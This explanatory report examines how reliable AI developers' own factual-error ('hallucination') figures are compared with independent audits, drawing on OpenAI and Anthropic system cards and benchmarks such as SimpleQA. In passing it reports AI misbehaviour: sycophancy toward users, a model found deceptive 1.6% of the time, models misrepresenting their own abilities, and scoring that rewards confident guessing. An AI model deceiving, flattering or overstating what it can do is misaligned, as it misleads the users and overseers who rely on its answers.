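# How reliable are AI developers' own measurements of factual errors, compared with independent audits?

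## What a factual error rate is and who measures it

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state things that are false. The companies that build them measure how often this happens and publish some of the results, usually when they release a new model. A typical figure comes from *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's 5 May announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT. In internal evaluations, OpenAI wrote, the new model "produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" than its predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant, on prompts about medicine, law, finance and other high-stakes subjects. "Hallucination" is the field's usual word for a factual error, meaning a false or invented statement.

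The improvement may well be large, but a reader of the announcement cannot tell how often either model is wrong. A drop from 20 false claims per hundred to 9.5 is a 52.5% reduction, and so is a drop from 2 to 0.95, but a doctor or a lawyer would treat those two products very differently. OpenAI also left out of the post how many prompts it used, the margin of error, and who or what decided that a claim was false. It is also unclear from the wording whether the new model is less likely to be wrong each time it asserts something or simply asserts less, since OpenAI describes its answers as "tighter". OpenAI fills some of these gaps in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), a longer technical document from the same day, where it explains its grading method and charts the error rates, but most people who saw the 52.5% figure probably never read that document.

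### Claims, answers and rates

A factual claim is a statement that someone could in principle check and find true or false. For example, "John Marshall wrote the opinion in Marbury v. Madison, which dates from 1803" contains two factual claims, while "You should talk to a lawyer" contains none.

Testers turn false claims into a rate in two main ways. The claim-level error rate is the share of all factual claims in a set of answers that a grader judges false. If a model makes 200 claims across 20 answers and 10 of them are false, the rate is 5%. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one false claim. In the same example, this rate is 50% if the 10 false claims are in 10 different answers, and 10% if they are all in two answers. OpenAI reports both rates in its card, but many researchers report only one. *HalluScore* (2026), which tests models on Arabic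 questions they tend to get wrong, marks each answer as hallucinated or not and reports the share that are hallucinated, which is a response-level rate.

A relative reduction is the fall in an error rate as a percentage of the older model's rate. If the rate falls from 10% to 6%, the relative reduction is 40%, though the number of wrong answers or claims falls by only four in every hundred.

An error rate also depends on whether the model can look things up while it answers. A closed-book test makes the model answer from memory, while a browsing-enabled test lets it search the web first, so the result depends partly on how well it searches and which pages it relies on. OpenAI says in the text of its card that the grader had web access, but not whether the tested models did. This omission matters because OpenAI's announcement lists "deciding when to use web search" among the new model's improvements.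 The model could make fewer false claims because it knows more or because it looks things up more often, and a customer who runs it with search switched off would want to know which.

Abstention means declining to answer or admitting ignorance. A model that replies "I don't know" to a question about an obscure court case makes no false claim but doesn't help the user. Testers disagree about how to score this. The survey *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) counts confident answers that the model should have withheld as hallucinations. An error rate that ignores abstentions will favour a model that rarely answers.

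A person or a program then has to decide which claims are false. Human experts are slow and expensive, so developers mostly use an automated grader, which is a second language model, often with web access, that checks the first model's answer. It might look up Marbury and mark "1813" as an error. Some tests give the grader a rubric, which lists criteria and the points each is worth, such as two points for naming the right court.

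Developers report results of this kind in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a model at release. OpenAI describes its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) as "a detailed report of the work we did". System cards usually cover much more than factual errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 includes tests of weapons risks, cyberattacks and the model's conduct as an agent. The developer writes the card and decides which tests to include.

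### False, unfaithful, incomplete or unwise

Published "hallucination rates" are hard to compare partly because the word covers largely unrelated failures. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) follow earlier researchers in separating factuality from faithfulness. A model makes a factual error if it names Jeddah, rather than Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia. If it reads a passage about plastic pollution harming marine life and answers that plastic disrupts recycling in cities, it is being unfaithful to the passage, even if that answer is true.

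Tests of factual accuracy and tests of faithfulness to a reference text can give opposite results for the same statement. Alansari and Luqman give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may be accurate, but a faithfulness test counts it as a hallucination because nothing in the reference text supports it. A model that faithfully summarises a mistaken document, however, will pass the test while repeating the mistake.

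The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) measured "closed domain" hallucination, where the model should stick to a text it has received, separately from "open domain" hallucination, for which OpenAI collected real-world examples flagged as not factual. *HalluScore* likewise marks each answer twice. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) deals mainly with the closed-domain kind, studying how chatbots answer questions about a supplied set of documents. In one of its examples, ChatGPT describes a possible US ban on TikTok as retaliation for Chinese policy, an interpretation absent from the cited source. That is a serious failure for a journalist, but it should be counted separately from a factual error such as getting the capital of Saudi Arabia wrong.

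A claim-level error rate misses omissions, because the grader can only check claims that the answer makes. For example, an answer on drug interactions may leave out the dangerous one without containing a false sentence. Rubrics can catch omissions, but a rubric score then combines them with false claims. *RubberDuckBench* (2026), a set of questions for AI coding assistants, addresses this by deducting points for each separately, with a larger deduction for invented information about a project or software library.

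Advice can be dangerous even when every statement in it is true. Telling someone with crushing chest pain that rest often relieves muscle strain is accurate, but it could kill them. OpenAI tests for bad advice and false claims separately. It scores health answers against rubrics in a test called HealthBench, and reports hallucinations in another section of its system card. Outside researchers often combine the two, especially in medicine, where "problematic answer" can mean false, incomplete or unsafe, so a rate of problematic answers isn't directly comparable with a developer's claim-level error rate.

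### Independence by degrees

Whoever runs a test makes many small choices, and a company that sells the model has reason to prefer some outcomes. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice in a keynote written up by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI): "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Chowdhury argued that this can bias the results.

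Independence is a matter of degree, though, and the answers to five questions show how independent a test is. Several of the questions draw on *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies. The paper covers safety and security in general, but it counts false medical information among the failures that developers need to prevent.

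1. Who writes the prompts? Anyone who knows where a model is weak can choose questions that expose the weakness or questions that miss it.
2. Who runs the model? The runner picks the version, the settings and how long the model may work on each answer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, quotes a disclaimer from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra: "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". An ordinary user may get a lower setting.
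3. Who grades? Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics and their own criteria for failure, since an auditor who merely validates a company's chosen method inherits its blind spots.
4. Who pays? Payment should not depend on the result, and Brundage and colleagues doubt that this rule is enough, because an auditor may still suspect that future work, or continued access, depends on pleasing the client.
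5. Who decides on publication? A company that prints its good results and shelves the bad ones can mislead without a single false number. Outside testers may face a version of this as well. OpenAI says it supports assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review". Such a review may do no more than protect secrets and fix mistakes, but the developer sees the findings first.

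Four common arrangements answer these questions differently.

| Arrangement | Writes prompts | Runs model | Grades | Pays | Decides on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private internal test | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Developer runs a public benchmark | Often outsiders | Developer | Developer, by a published method | Developer | Developer |
| Rival developer's test | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival | Rival |
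| Outside audit | Auditor | Auditor | Auditor or recruited experts | Auditor or its funders | Auditor |

The 52.5% figure belongs in the top row because OpenAI filled every role. Outsiders can't rerun the test without the prompts. An advantage of internal tests is that the developer can draw on what users actually ask, which outsiders rarely see.

A public benchmark is a test that others can also run, so a developer who reports an implausible score risks being found out. Developers still choose which benchmarks to report and which settings to use. A developer may also have created the benchmark itself. OpenAI, for example, created HealthBench and reports its own models' scores on it.

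When a rival tests a model, the model's maker doesn't control the test, but the rival has a commercial interest in the model doing badly. OpenAI's launch posts also include tables comparing its models with competitors', but according to Forlini, OpenAI generally takes the competitors' scores from published leaderboards and does not run the competing models itself.

An independent audit is a test designed, run, graded and published by people whom the model's developer neither controls nor pays. This excludes the developer's internal audit department and any contractor on its payroll, however honest. Brundage and colleagues also require deep access to non-public information before they call something an audit, because outsiders who see only the public product can miss a great deal. I would not give that concern too much weight for factual errors.

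People rely on the public product, and anyone can check its answers. Outside auditors also have interests, since some sell competing tools or evaluation services, and alarming results attract more attention than dull ones. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, accepts that third-party assessments can add methodological independence and confirm a company's claims, though it recommends them only "where appropriate".

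### What makes an error rate reliable

Independence removes one motive for distorting an error rate but no other source of error, so it isn't enough to make the rate reliable. A reliable rate should be repeatable, accurate about the thing measured, representative of real use, and fully reported. A figure can have any of these properties without the others.

A measurement is repeatable if someone who reruns the test gets roughly the same number. Language models' answers vary from one run to the next, and so do automated graders' verdicts. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that a score reflects one specific setup, including the saved version of the model, the computing time it gets and the configuration of the grader. Forlini found that the hallucination rate in OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for GPT-6 Astra halved between two versions of the page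 and had returned to its original value by the following evening. OpenAI attributed such changes to ordinary noise and to fixes meant to give its best estimate. Rerunning an old comparison can also become impractical when developers retire models. OpenAI planned to retire GPT-5.3 Instant three months after the May announcement, and its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) announced replacements for GPT-5.5 Instant as well.

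Researchers say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test meant to count false statements should count only false statements and miss few of them. If a grader overlooks the same fabricated court case every time, the resulting error rate will be repeatable but too low. A test that marks down omissions and reports the total as a hallucination rate also lacks construct validity, even if every mark is fair.

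Whether a result is representative depends on how closely the test resembles what people do with the product. Brundage and colleagues call this ecological validity, and they also want auditors to verify that the system tested is the one the company has deployed. OpenAI deliberately chose prompts on which its models were likely to fail. This is a sensible way to make a test sensitive enough to compare two models, but OpenAI warns that the resulting rates do not show how often ChatGPT users meet errors, so a patient cannot use them to judge how much to trust the next answer. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) instead labelled 400 real dialogues, which are closer to ordinary use but can hardly represent everything people ask.

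Full reporting lets a reader judge the other three properties. It should include at least the underlying rates for both models, the number of prompts, the margin of error, whether the models could search, and evidence that the grader is right when it calls a claim false. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the GPT-6 Astra system card does not include the number of items in OpenAI's internal hallucination test.

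It is reasonable to keep the prompts private, since a developer could train on them and make the test worthless. The Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for stating an evaluation's purpose and method clearly while withholding sensitive material, according to a summary by its British counterpart, UK AISI. A tester can publish the number of prompts and how it chose them without publishing the prompts. It should also disclose changes in method. OpenAI cautions that the graders and datasets in its content-safety tests change over time, and that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable.

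## Developers' error rates on prompts drawn from user conversations

Since August 2025 OpenAI has tested most of its main ChatGPT models for factual errors on prompts taken from real conversations or chosen to resemble them. Figures such as the 52.5% reduction come from these tests.

### From a conversation to an error rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains an early description of the method. OpenAI has a new model and an older one answer prompts that represent what people type into ChatGPT. A grading model with web access picks out the factual claims in each answer and looks for evidence for or against them. OpenAI uses the results to calculate claim-level and response-level error rates.

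The measured error rate depends heavily on how the grader divides an answer into claims. OpenAI explains this fully only for another test in the same card, which uses public prompts and for which it published the exact grading instructions. In that test, OpenAI's o3 model lists every factual claim relevant to the prompt. Other copies of o3 then receive the claims in batches of ten, along with the prompt and the answer, and use a browsing tool to mark each claim true, false or unsure. For the test on ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI mentions "claims extracted by the grader", which suggests a similar procedure. It also reports that human checkers agreed with the grader's verdicts 75% of the time.

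In 2025 the grader also classified errors as major or minor. The claim-level rate included both kinds, while the response-level rate counted only answers with a major error. OpenAI didn't define the difference, so it's unclear whether a small numerical error in a drug dose, which can matter a great deal, would count as major.

By May 2026, when OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant, it was using three prompt sets:

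- The factuality-heavy set, which OpenAI calls its primary one, represents ChatGPT conversations that turn on facts. Presumably it leaves out requests for poems.
- The user-flagged set consists of conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. OpenAI removes identifying details from them first.
- The high-stakes set consists of difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. OpenAI doesn't say whether these came from users or whether staff or experts wrote them, though this is the set behind the 52.5% headline.

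OpenAI's warning that its results don't show how often users encounter errors applies to all three sets. The warning is plainly right for the user-flagged and high-stakes sets, but puzzling for the factuality-heavy set. If those prompts are representative of fact-heavy conversations, the error rate on them should be close to the rate people encounter when they ask ChatGPT factual questions. But OpenAI also says it selected the prompts to show where the model is most likely to fail. It is hard to see how both descriptions can be true without knowing how OpenAI sampled the prompts.

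### The August 2025 baseline

GPT-5 came as two main models. The faster one, gpt-5-main, replaced GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it replies, replaced o3. OpenAI charted error rates for all four models on prompts representing ChatGPT conversations, with web browsing on.

| Model | Claims with an error | Answers with a major error | Correct claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
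| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The last column makes these figures the most informative in the series, because it lets readers see whether a model makes fewer errors by being more accurate or by saying less. An average o3 answer must have contained about 8.8 claims, of which 1.1 were wrong. An average gpt-5-thinking answer must have contained about 7.5 claims, of which 0.3 were wrong. The number of wrong claims per answer fell by about 70%, while the number of correct claims fell by 0.5.

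The quicker model shows more of a trade-off. Its claim-level error rate was 26% lower than GPT-4o's. The number of wrong claims per answer fell by about 38%, from 1.0 to 0.6, but the number of correct claims also fell, by 13%. Part of the drop in wrong claims therefore came from the model making fewer claims. Whether that helps users depends on whether the missing claims were padding or information they needed. OpenAI doesn't report the number of correct claims per answer in the text of its later cards.

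Most of the errors also appear to have been either minor or clustered in the same answers. gpt-5-thinking made roughly one wrong claim for every three answers, but only one answer in 21 contained a major error.

OpenAI's prompts from real use seem harder than the public ones. In its test on public prompts with browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 0.7% to 1.0% of gpt-5-thinking's claims, compared with 4.5% on the ChatGPT prompts. Some of the gap may come from differences in grading. Even so, reporting only the public test would have made the model look much more accurate.

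### Four error rates for GPT-5.2

OpenAI repeated the test for GPT-5.2 Thinking in December 2025. *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the model was as factual as its predecessors or slightly more so, and presents the results in charts. Press coverage of the release gave at least four different error rates for the model.

OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing GPT-5.2*, reports that answers with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives the rates behind that reduction, 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 6.2% for GPT-5.2. Aigazine's news item *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40%* reports errors in 0.8% of claims and major errors in 5.8% of answers. A 2025 blog post, *GPT‑5.2*, cites a Mashable report that the model hallucinates 10.9% of the time on average, and less with browsing.

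All four figures could be correct. The first is a share of claims, and the next two are shares of answers. Those two may have been measured at different settings, since OpenAI ran the launch-post test at maximum reasoning effort with search on. The 10.9% is most likely the share of answers with a major error when the model could not search. A reader who saw only one of these figures, labeled "hallucination rate", could misjudge what it meant by a factor of more than ten.

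The same problem affects the card's breakdown by subject. OpenAI used a classifier to pick out prompts on business and marketing research, finance and tax, law and regulation, academic essays, and current events. With browsing on, the card reports an error rate below 1% in all five areas. Because about one answer in 17 contained a major error overall, these rates are almost certainly shares of claims, and reading them as shares of answers would make the model seem far more reliable than it is.

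The size of the improvement depends heavily on which earlier model is used for comparison. By Aigazine's figures, GPT-5.1 Thinking made errors in 1.5% of claims and major errors in 8.8% of answers, which was worse than the older GPT-5 Thinking, at 1.1% and 7.3%. The new model cut the share of faulty answers by about a third compared with GPT-5.1, but by about a fifth compared with GPT-5. It was natural for OpenAI to choose the immediate predecessor, but part of the reported gain only reversed GPT-5.1's decline. In the Mashable figures, however, each model improves on the last, from 16.8% to 12.7% to 10.9%.

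The December values for GPT-5 Thinking are also hard to reconcile with the August ones. In August, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of the model's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its answers. In December, for nominally the same model and the same kind of prompt, the share of claims with errors was down by three quarters, to 1.1%, while the share of answers with major errors was up by half, to 7.3%.

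A change in the model would normally move both rates in the same direction, so a change in the test is the more likely explanation. Dividing answers into smaller claims would explain much of the discrepancy. At August's 7.5 claims per answer, an error rate of 1.1% means about 0.08 wrong claims per answer. For 7.3% of answers to contain a major error, nearly all of those wrong claims would have to be major and occur in different answers. If the grader had started to find 20 or 30 claims in each answer, the two figures would be easy to reconcile. OpenAI may also have changed the prompts or the grader, and it says its comparison values come from the latest versions of older models.

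Whatever the cause, figures from different system cards can't be compared directly. The December chart shows OpenAI's rate of false claims falling by about 27% in four months, but comparing August's 4.5% with GPT-5.2's 0.8% would suggest a fall of 82%.

### From error rates to relative reductions

OpenAI's next results, for GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, came from harder prompts. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* describes two tests, one on high-stakes subjects and the other based on users' feedback. The headline figures were all relative reductions. According to eWeek's *GPT-5.3 Instant Arrives*, errors on the high-stakes prompts fell by 26.8% with web access and 19.7% without it, and errors on conversations that users had flagged fell by 22.5% and 9.6%, respectively.

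OpenAI helpfully split these results by web access. The improvement was larger with search in both tests, and more than twice as large on the user-flagged conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) says the model gives richer answers when it searches, so better searching probably explains much of the gain. A business that runs the model without search should expect the smaller improvement.

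GPT-5.4 Thinking followed three days later. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) cover health, bias, prompt injection and several other subjects, but not factual errors.

OpenAI resumed reporting factual errors in its system card with GPT-5.5 Instant in May. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports a 37.3% reduction in inaccurate claims on user-flagged conversations, besides the 52.5% reduction on high-stakes prompts. By then OpenAI had changed its response-level rate from the share of answers with a major error, which it used for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, to the share with any error. The new standard is stricter and reasonable, but the change again prevents direct comparison with earlier rates.

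In August 2026 OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that update, reports that Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on all three prompt sets. Luna reduced them by over 60% on the high-stakes set and about 30% on the other two. OpenAI calls Sol's improvement statistically significant but doesn't say this of Luna's.

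A reduction of that size on all three sets is a strong result, since an improvement on only one set could come from training on similar prompts. But it is unclear whether the 60% refers to claims or to answers, and which version of GPT-5.5 Instant OpenAI used for comparison. OpenAI updated that model in May and June, and it lists the updates separately in its tests of disallowed content, but for factual errors it names only "GPT-5.5 Instant". If it meant the original release, users may already have had some of the improvement before August.

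The three reductions on high-stakes prompts, from March, May and August, can be multiplied together only if the prompts, the grader, the search settings and the models used for comparison stayed the same throughout. Multiplying them would give a fall of about 86% in five months, a figure OpenAI has not claimed.

### GPT-6 Astra and a figure that changed overnight

The hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) keeps only the user-flagged set. OpenAI also dropped the claim-level rate. It reports the share of answers with any error and adds a new measure, the share of answers that repeat the specific error the user had flagged. The appendix on two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, uses only this test. OpenAI writes that Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and is significantly less likely to repeat the flagged ones, but it gives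 the numbers only in a chart.

The new measure makes grading easier because a person has already pointed to the mistake, so the grader doesn't have to decide whether anything in a long answer is false. But users can be wrong about what is an error, and they flag only what they notice. A model could also avoid the old mistake and make a new one, so the measure needs to be read alongside the other rate. Both rates are based on known failures of earlier models, which tends to make a newer model look better.

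OpenAI found that the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings. This matters for ordinary users because OpenAI wrote in August that the lowest settings account for "the vast majority of usage".

A table in OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores on an "Internal hallucination benchmark" of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It lists no scores on that benchmark for Anthropic's or Google's models. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts it used, or whether the figures are percentages of claims or of answers.

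The widely seen 4.2% figure may not measure factual errors about the world. It appears in a table on alignment, among tests of whether the model breaks rules. Elsewhere in the post, OpenAI describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation" of misleading claims a model makes about its own abilities, and says that in one evaluation Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent what it can do. The ratio of 12.2 to 4.2 is similar, at 2.9. OpenAI does not connect the two results, and the match could be a coincidence, but the post does not rule out that the 4.2% measures how often Astra makes false claims about itself.

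This is also the figure that halved on launch day and then returned to its original value. Forlini reconstructed the sequence for *Fortune* from archived copies of the page:

| Time (US Eastern) | What happened | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 September, shortly after 2 p.m. | OpenAI publishes the post, then withdraws it | | |
| 2:23 p.m. | First archived copy | 4.2% | 12.2% |
| 3:11 p.m. | Fifth archived copy | 4.2% | |
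| 3:32 and 3:50 p.m. | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, share the link, which fails for many readers | | |
| 5:20 p.m. | Sixth archived copy, with the post widely visible | 2% | 9.4% |
| 4 September, 8:12 p.m. | *Fortune* publishes its article | 4.2% | 12.2% |

OpenAI first blamed the withdrawal on a bug in its publishing software and then on an internet outage. It later said it could not disclose the reason, but that it was unrelated to the scores. Commenting on the scores, a spokesperson mentioned fixes and said noise was usually "within a few percentage points".

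If a few points of noise are normal, the margin of error on a score of 4.2% is nearly as large as the score, and OpenAI should have reported that margin. But both models' rates fell together, by 2.2 and 2.8 points, and then returned exactly to where they had started, which looks more like a change to the test that OpenAI later reversed than random noise. While the rates were lower, Astra's advantage over Sol grew from 66% fewer errors to 79% fewer.

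The episode is weak evidence of deliberate inflation, because OpenAI ended up with the less flattering numbers and Forlini found other revisions that helped Anthropic's models. But it shows how easily one of these figures can halve without a visible explanation. OpenAI handled a later mistake better. When it corrected Astra's scores on the medical test HealthBench on 22 September, it recorded the date and the cause (a misconfiguration) in the system card's change log.

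OpenAI says in a footnote to the post that "GPT-5.6 Sol" means the version in its programming interface and its coding and work products, and that the version in ordinary ChatGPT chats differs slightly. The 12.2% is therefore for a slightly different version from the one most people chatting with ChatGPT were using.

### What OpenAI leaves out

OpenAI's reporting varies from release to release, and some details are missing throughout.

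| Detail | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|
| Number of prompts | Not stated in the hallucination sections for GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 Instant, the August GPT-5.6 update or GPT-6 Astra |
| The prompts themselves | None from the three sets |
| Grading instructions | Only for the public-prompt test of August 2025 |
| Breakdown by subject | Five areas for GPT-5.2; later, a single figure for medicine, law and finance together |
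| Absolute error rates | Mostly in charts, with relative reductions or general descriptions in the text |
| Margin of error | No confidence intervals in the text; "statistically significant" for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Web search by the tested model | Stated for GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant; missing from the text for GPT-5.5 Instant and the August update |

Developers have a good reason not to publish the prompts, which include people's private conversations about their health, debts and legal troubles. Removing names doesn't always make such a conversation anonymous. But developers could publish the number of prompts, a confidence interval, and separate rates for medicine and law without exposing anyone. Separate rates would be especially useful, because the combined rate could fall by half even if a model improved greatly on tax questions and barely at all on drug interactions.

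OpenAI does report such details for other tests in the same cards. It says it used over 600 prompts to test for gender stereotypes, and it gives 95% confidence intervals for resistance to attempts to bypass safety training. For a test of misconduct in coding work in the Astra card, OpenAI replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff. It reports 34 serious flags for Astra (0.063%) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%), along with the relative reduction of 53%. If OpenAI had reported factual errors in this form, most of the questions above would not arise.

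### What only OpenAI can see

Despite these gaps, the design uses what people actually ask, which no outside test can match. Real users leave out important facts, return to a subject after ten other messages, and build false assumptions into their questions. Outside researchers have to guess at this behavior or work from a small donated or public sample, such as the 400 dialogues in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*. OpenAI can draw on as many conversations as it likes, in proportion to how common each kind is, and test a model on them before releasing it. It also receives users' complaints, which point to errors that a benchmark author might never think of.

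Some evidence suggests that tests built this way predict how a model behaves after release. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports a test of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, on prompts resembling real traffic. gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o. In early trials with real users, sycophancy fell by a similar amount, 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Tests on prompts designed to provoke failure may predict less well. In August 2026 OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, but saw no matching increase in bad answers in trials with real users. The three prompt sets for factual errors lie somewhere between these two cases.

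OpenAI could also estimate how often ordinary users encounter false statements, as it has already done for other kinds of failure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, had the new model rewrite the last reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. It estimated that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, but acknowledged that traffic changes over time and that it could not reproduce every context faithfully. Earlier, OpenAI had monitored large samples of trial traffic and found that GPT-5.2 Thinking was deceptive 1.6% of the time, where deception included made-up facts and citations.

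Factual errors are harder to estimate than harassment, because the grader has to research each claim and will sometimes be wrong. If 1% of claims are false, a grader that wrongly rejects 2% of the true ones will report about three times the real rate. OpenAI would have to publish the grader's error rate with the estimate, or have people check a sample and correct the estimate accordingly.

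## Developers' question banks and expert-written grading criteria

Grading answers to real conversations takes a lot of work because the grader must find and research each claim. Developers can avoid most of that work by deciding in advance what counts as a good answer. For simple facts, they write a bank of short questions with one agreed answer each. For subjects such as medicine, where a good answer can take many forms, they pay experts to write rubrics. Developers publish many of these tests, so outsiders can read the questions, which they can't do with OpenAI's sets of user conversations.

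### Short questions with one agreed answer

OpenAI released SimpleQA, the best-known question bank of this kind, in 2024 (Wei, Karina and colleagues, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). It contains 4,326 questions, such as who received the IEEE's Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question needed a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Two people answered each question independently, and OpenAI kept only those on which they agreed.

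OpenAI also selected questions that its own models got wrong. Each question writer saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and had to start again if none of the four was wrong. GPT-4o got only 38% of the finished set right, but as with OpenAI's conversation sets, this score is a poor guide to its accuracy in ordinary use.

An automated grader compares each answer with the agreed one and gives one of three grades:

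- Correct, if the answer contains the agreed fact and nothing that contradicts it.
- Incorrect, if it contradicts the agreed fact, even with some hedging.
- Not attempted, if it neither gives the agreed fact in full nor contradicts it.

Grading short answers is much easier than checking a page of medical advice, and the grader needs no web access. However, the test covers only isolated facts. Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions also makes fewer errors in long answers.

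The agreed answers can be wrong. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, and the new answers matched the agreed ones 94.4% of the time. After looking into the mismatches, OpenAI estimated that about 3% of the set was faulty. That hardly matters for a model that gets 38% right, but for one that gets 95% right, mistakes in the answer key could account for more than half of the apparent errors.

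Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) at Google corrected OpenAI's question set in *SimpleQA Verified*. They found wrong answers, redundant questions and an unbalanced mix of topics, and they cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000. They also reconciled sources that disagreed and rewrote the grader's instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the revised test, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Google published all 1,000 questions, so anyone can compare them with OpenAI's originals to check whether the selection favored Google's model.

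### Why counting only correct answers rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this teaches models to guess when they are unsure. A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Developers compete on these tests, so they have a reason to favor models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that almost all gave no credit for expressing uncertainty.

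OpenAI, where most of the paper's authors work, illustrated the argument with two of its own models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini was slightly more accurate, answering 24% of the questions correctly to gpt-5-thinking-mini's 22%. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and almost never declined to answer, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined 52%. Most people would probably prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini when a wrong answer could do harm, such as when looking up a drug dose.

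Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting points for wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses *k* points and the model has a probability *p* of being right, an attempt earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). A penalty of 1 point makes it worth answering above 50% confidence, 3 points above 75%, and 9 points above 90%. No single penalty is right for every use, since a wrong answer does far more harm in a hospital than in a pub quiz.

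### Anthropic's closed-book results

Anthropic has adopted a version of this scoring. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, Anthropic separates errors about the world from errors about the model's own situation, such as replying to an attachment that the user never sent. It measures the first kind with four closed-book tests:

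- 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's private set of difficult questions written by people.
- SimpleQA Verified.
- AA-Omniscience, a bank of questions on about 40 topics from the testing company Artificial Analysis.
- ECLeKTic, a Google test in twelve languages.

Anthropic reports a net score on each, which is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Abstentions count as zero. A wrong answer loses 1 point, as much as a correct answer earns, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% sure.

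Anthropic also tests false-premise questions, which contain a mistaken assumption. An example would be "Why did Marie Curie turn down her second Nobel Prize?", since she accepted it. A model can fail by inventing a reason. Ordinary question banks miss this weakness because their writers include only questions that have a true answer.

Anthropic's figures for 100Q-Hard are hard to interpret because nobody outside the company can read the questions. Anthropic also used the set in its earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that card, Mythos Preview got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27% wrong. The summary describes this as nearly double the 41% that Claude Opus 4.6 got right, but it is a little under one and a half times as much. This error is a good reason to check important figures against the card itself.

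The most detailed breakdown covers AA-Omniscience and appears in the card for Claude Sonnet 5, which Anthropic published on 30 June 2026. In the table below, figures marked "about" are calculated from the net scores and shares of wrong answers that Anthropic gives.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 49% | 35.0% | about 16% | 0.14 |
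| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.9% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 51% | 30.3% | about 18% | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 58% | 21.2% | about 21% | 0.37 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 72% | 21.7% | about 7% | 0.50 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 73% | 20.9% | 5.7% | 0.53 |

The results for the two Sonnet models support the argument about guessing. Sonnet 5 scored slightly lower on accuracy than the model it replaced, but it gave about a quarter fewer wrong answers because it declined to answer more often. Its net score was therefore higher.

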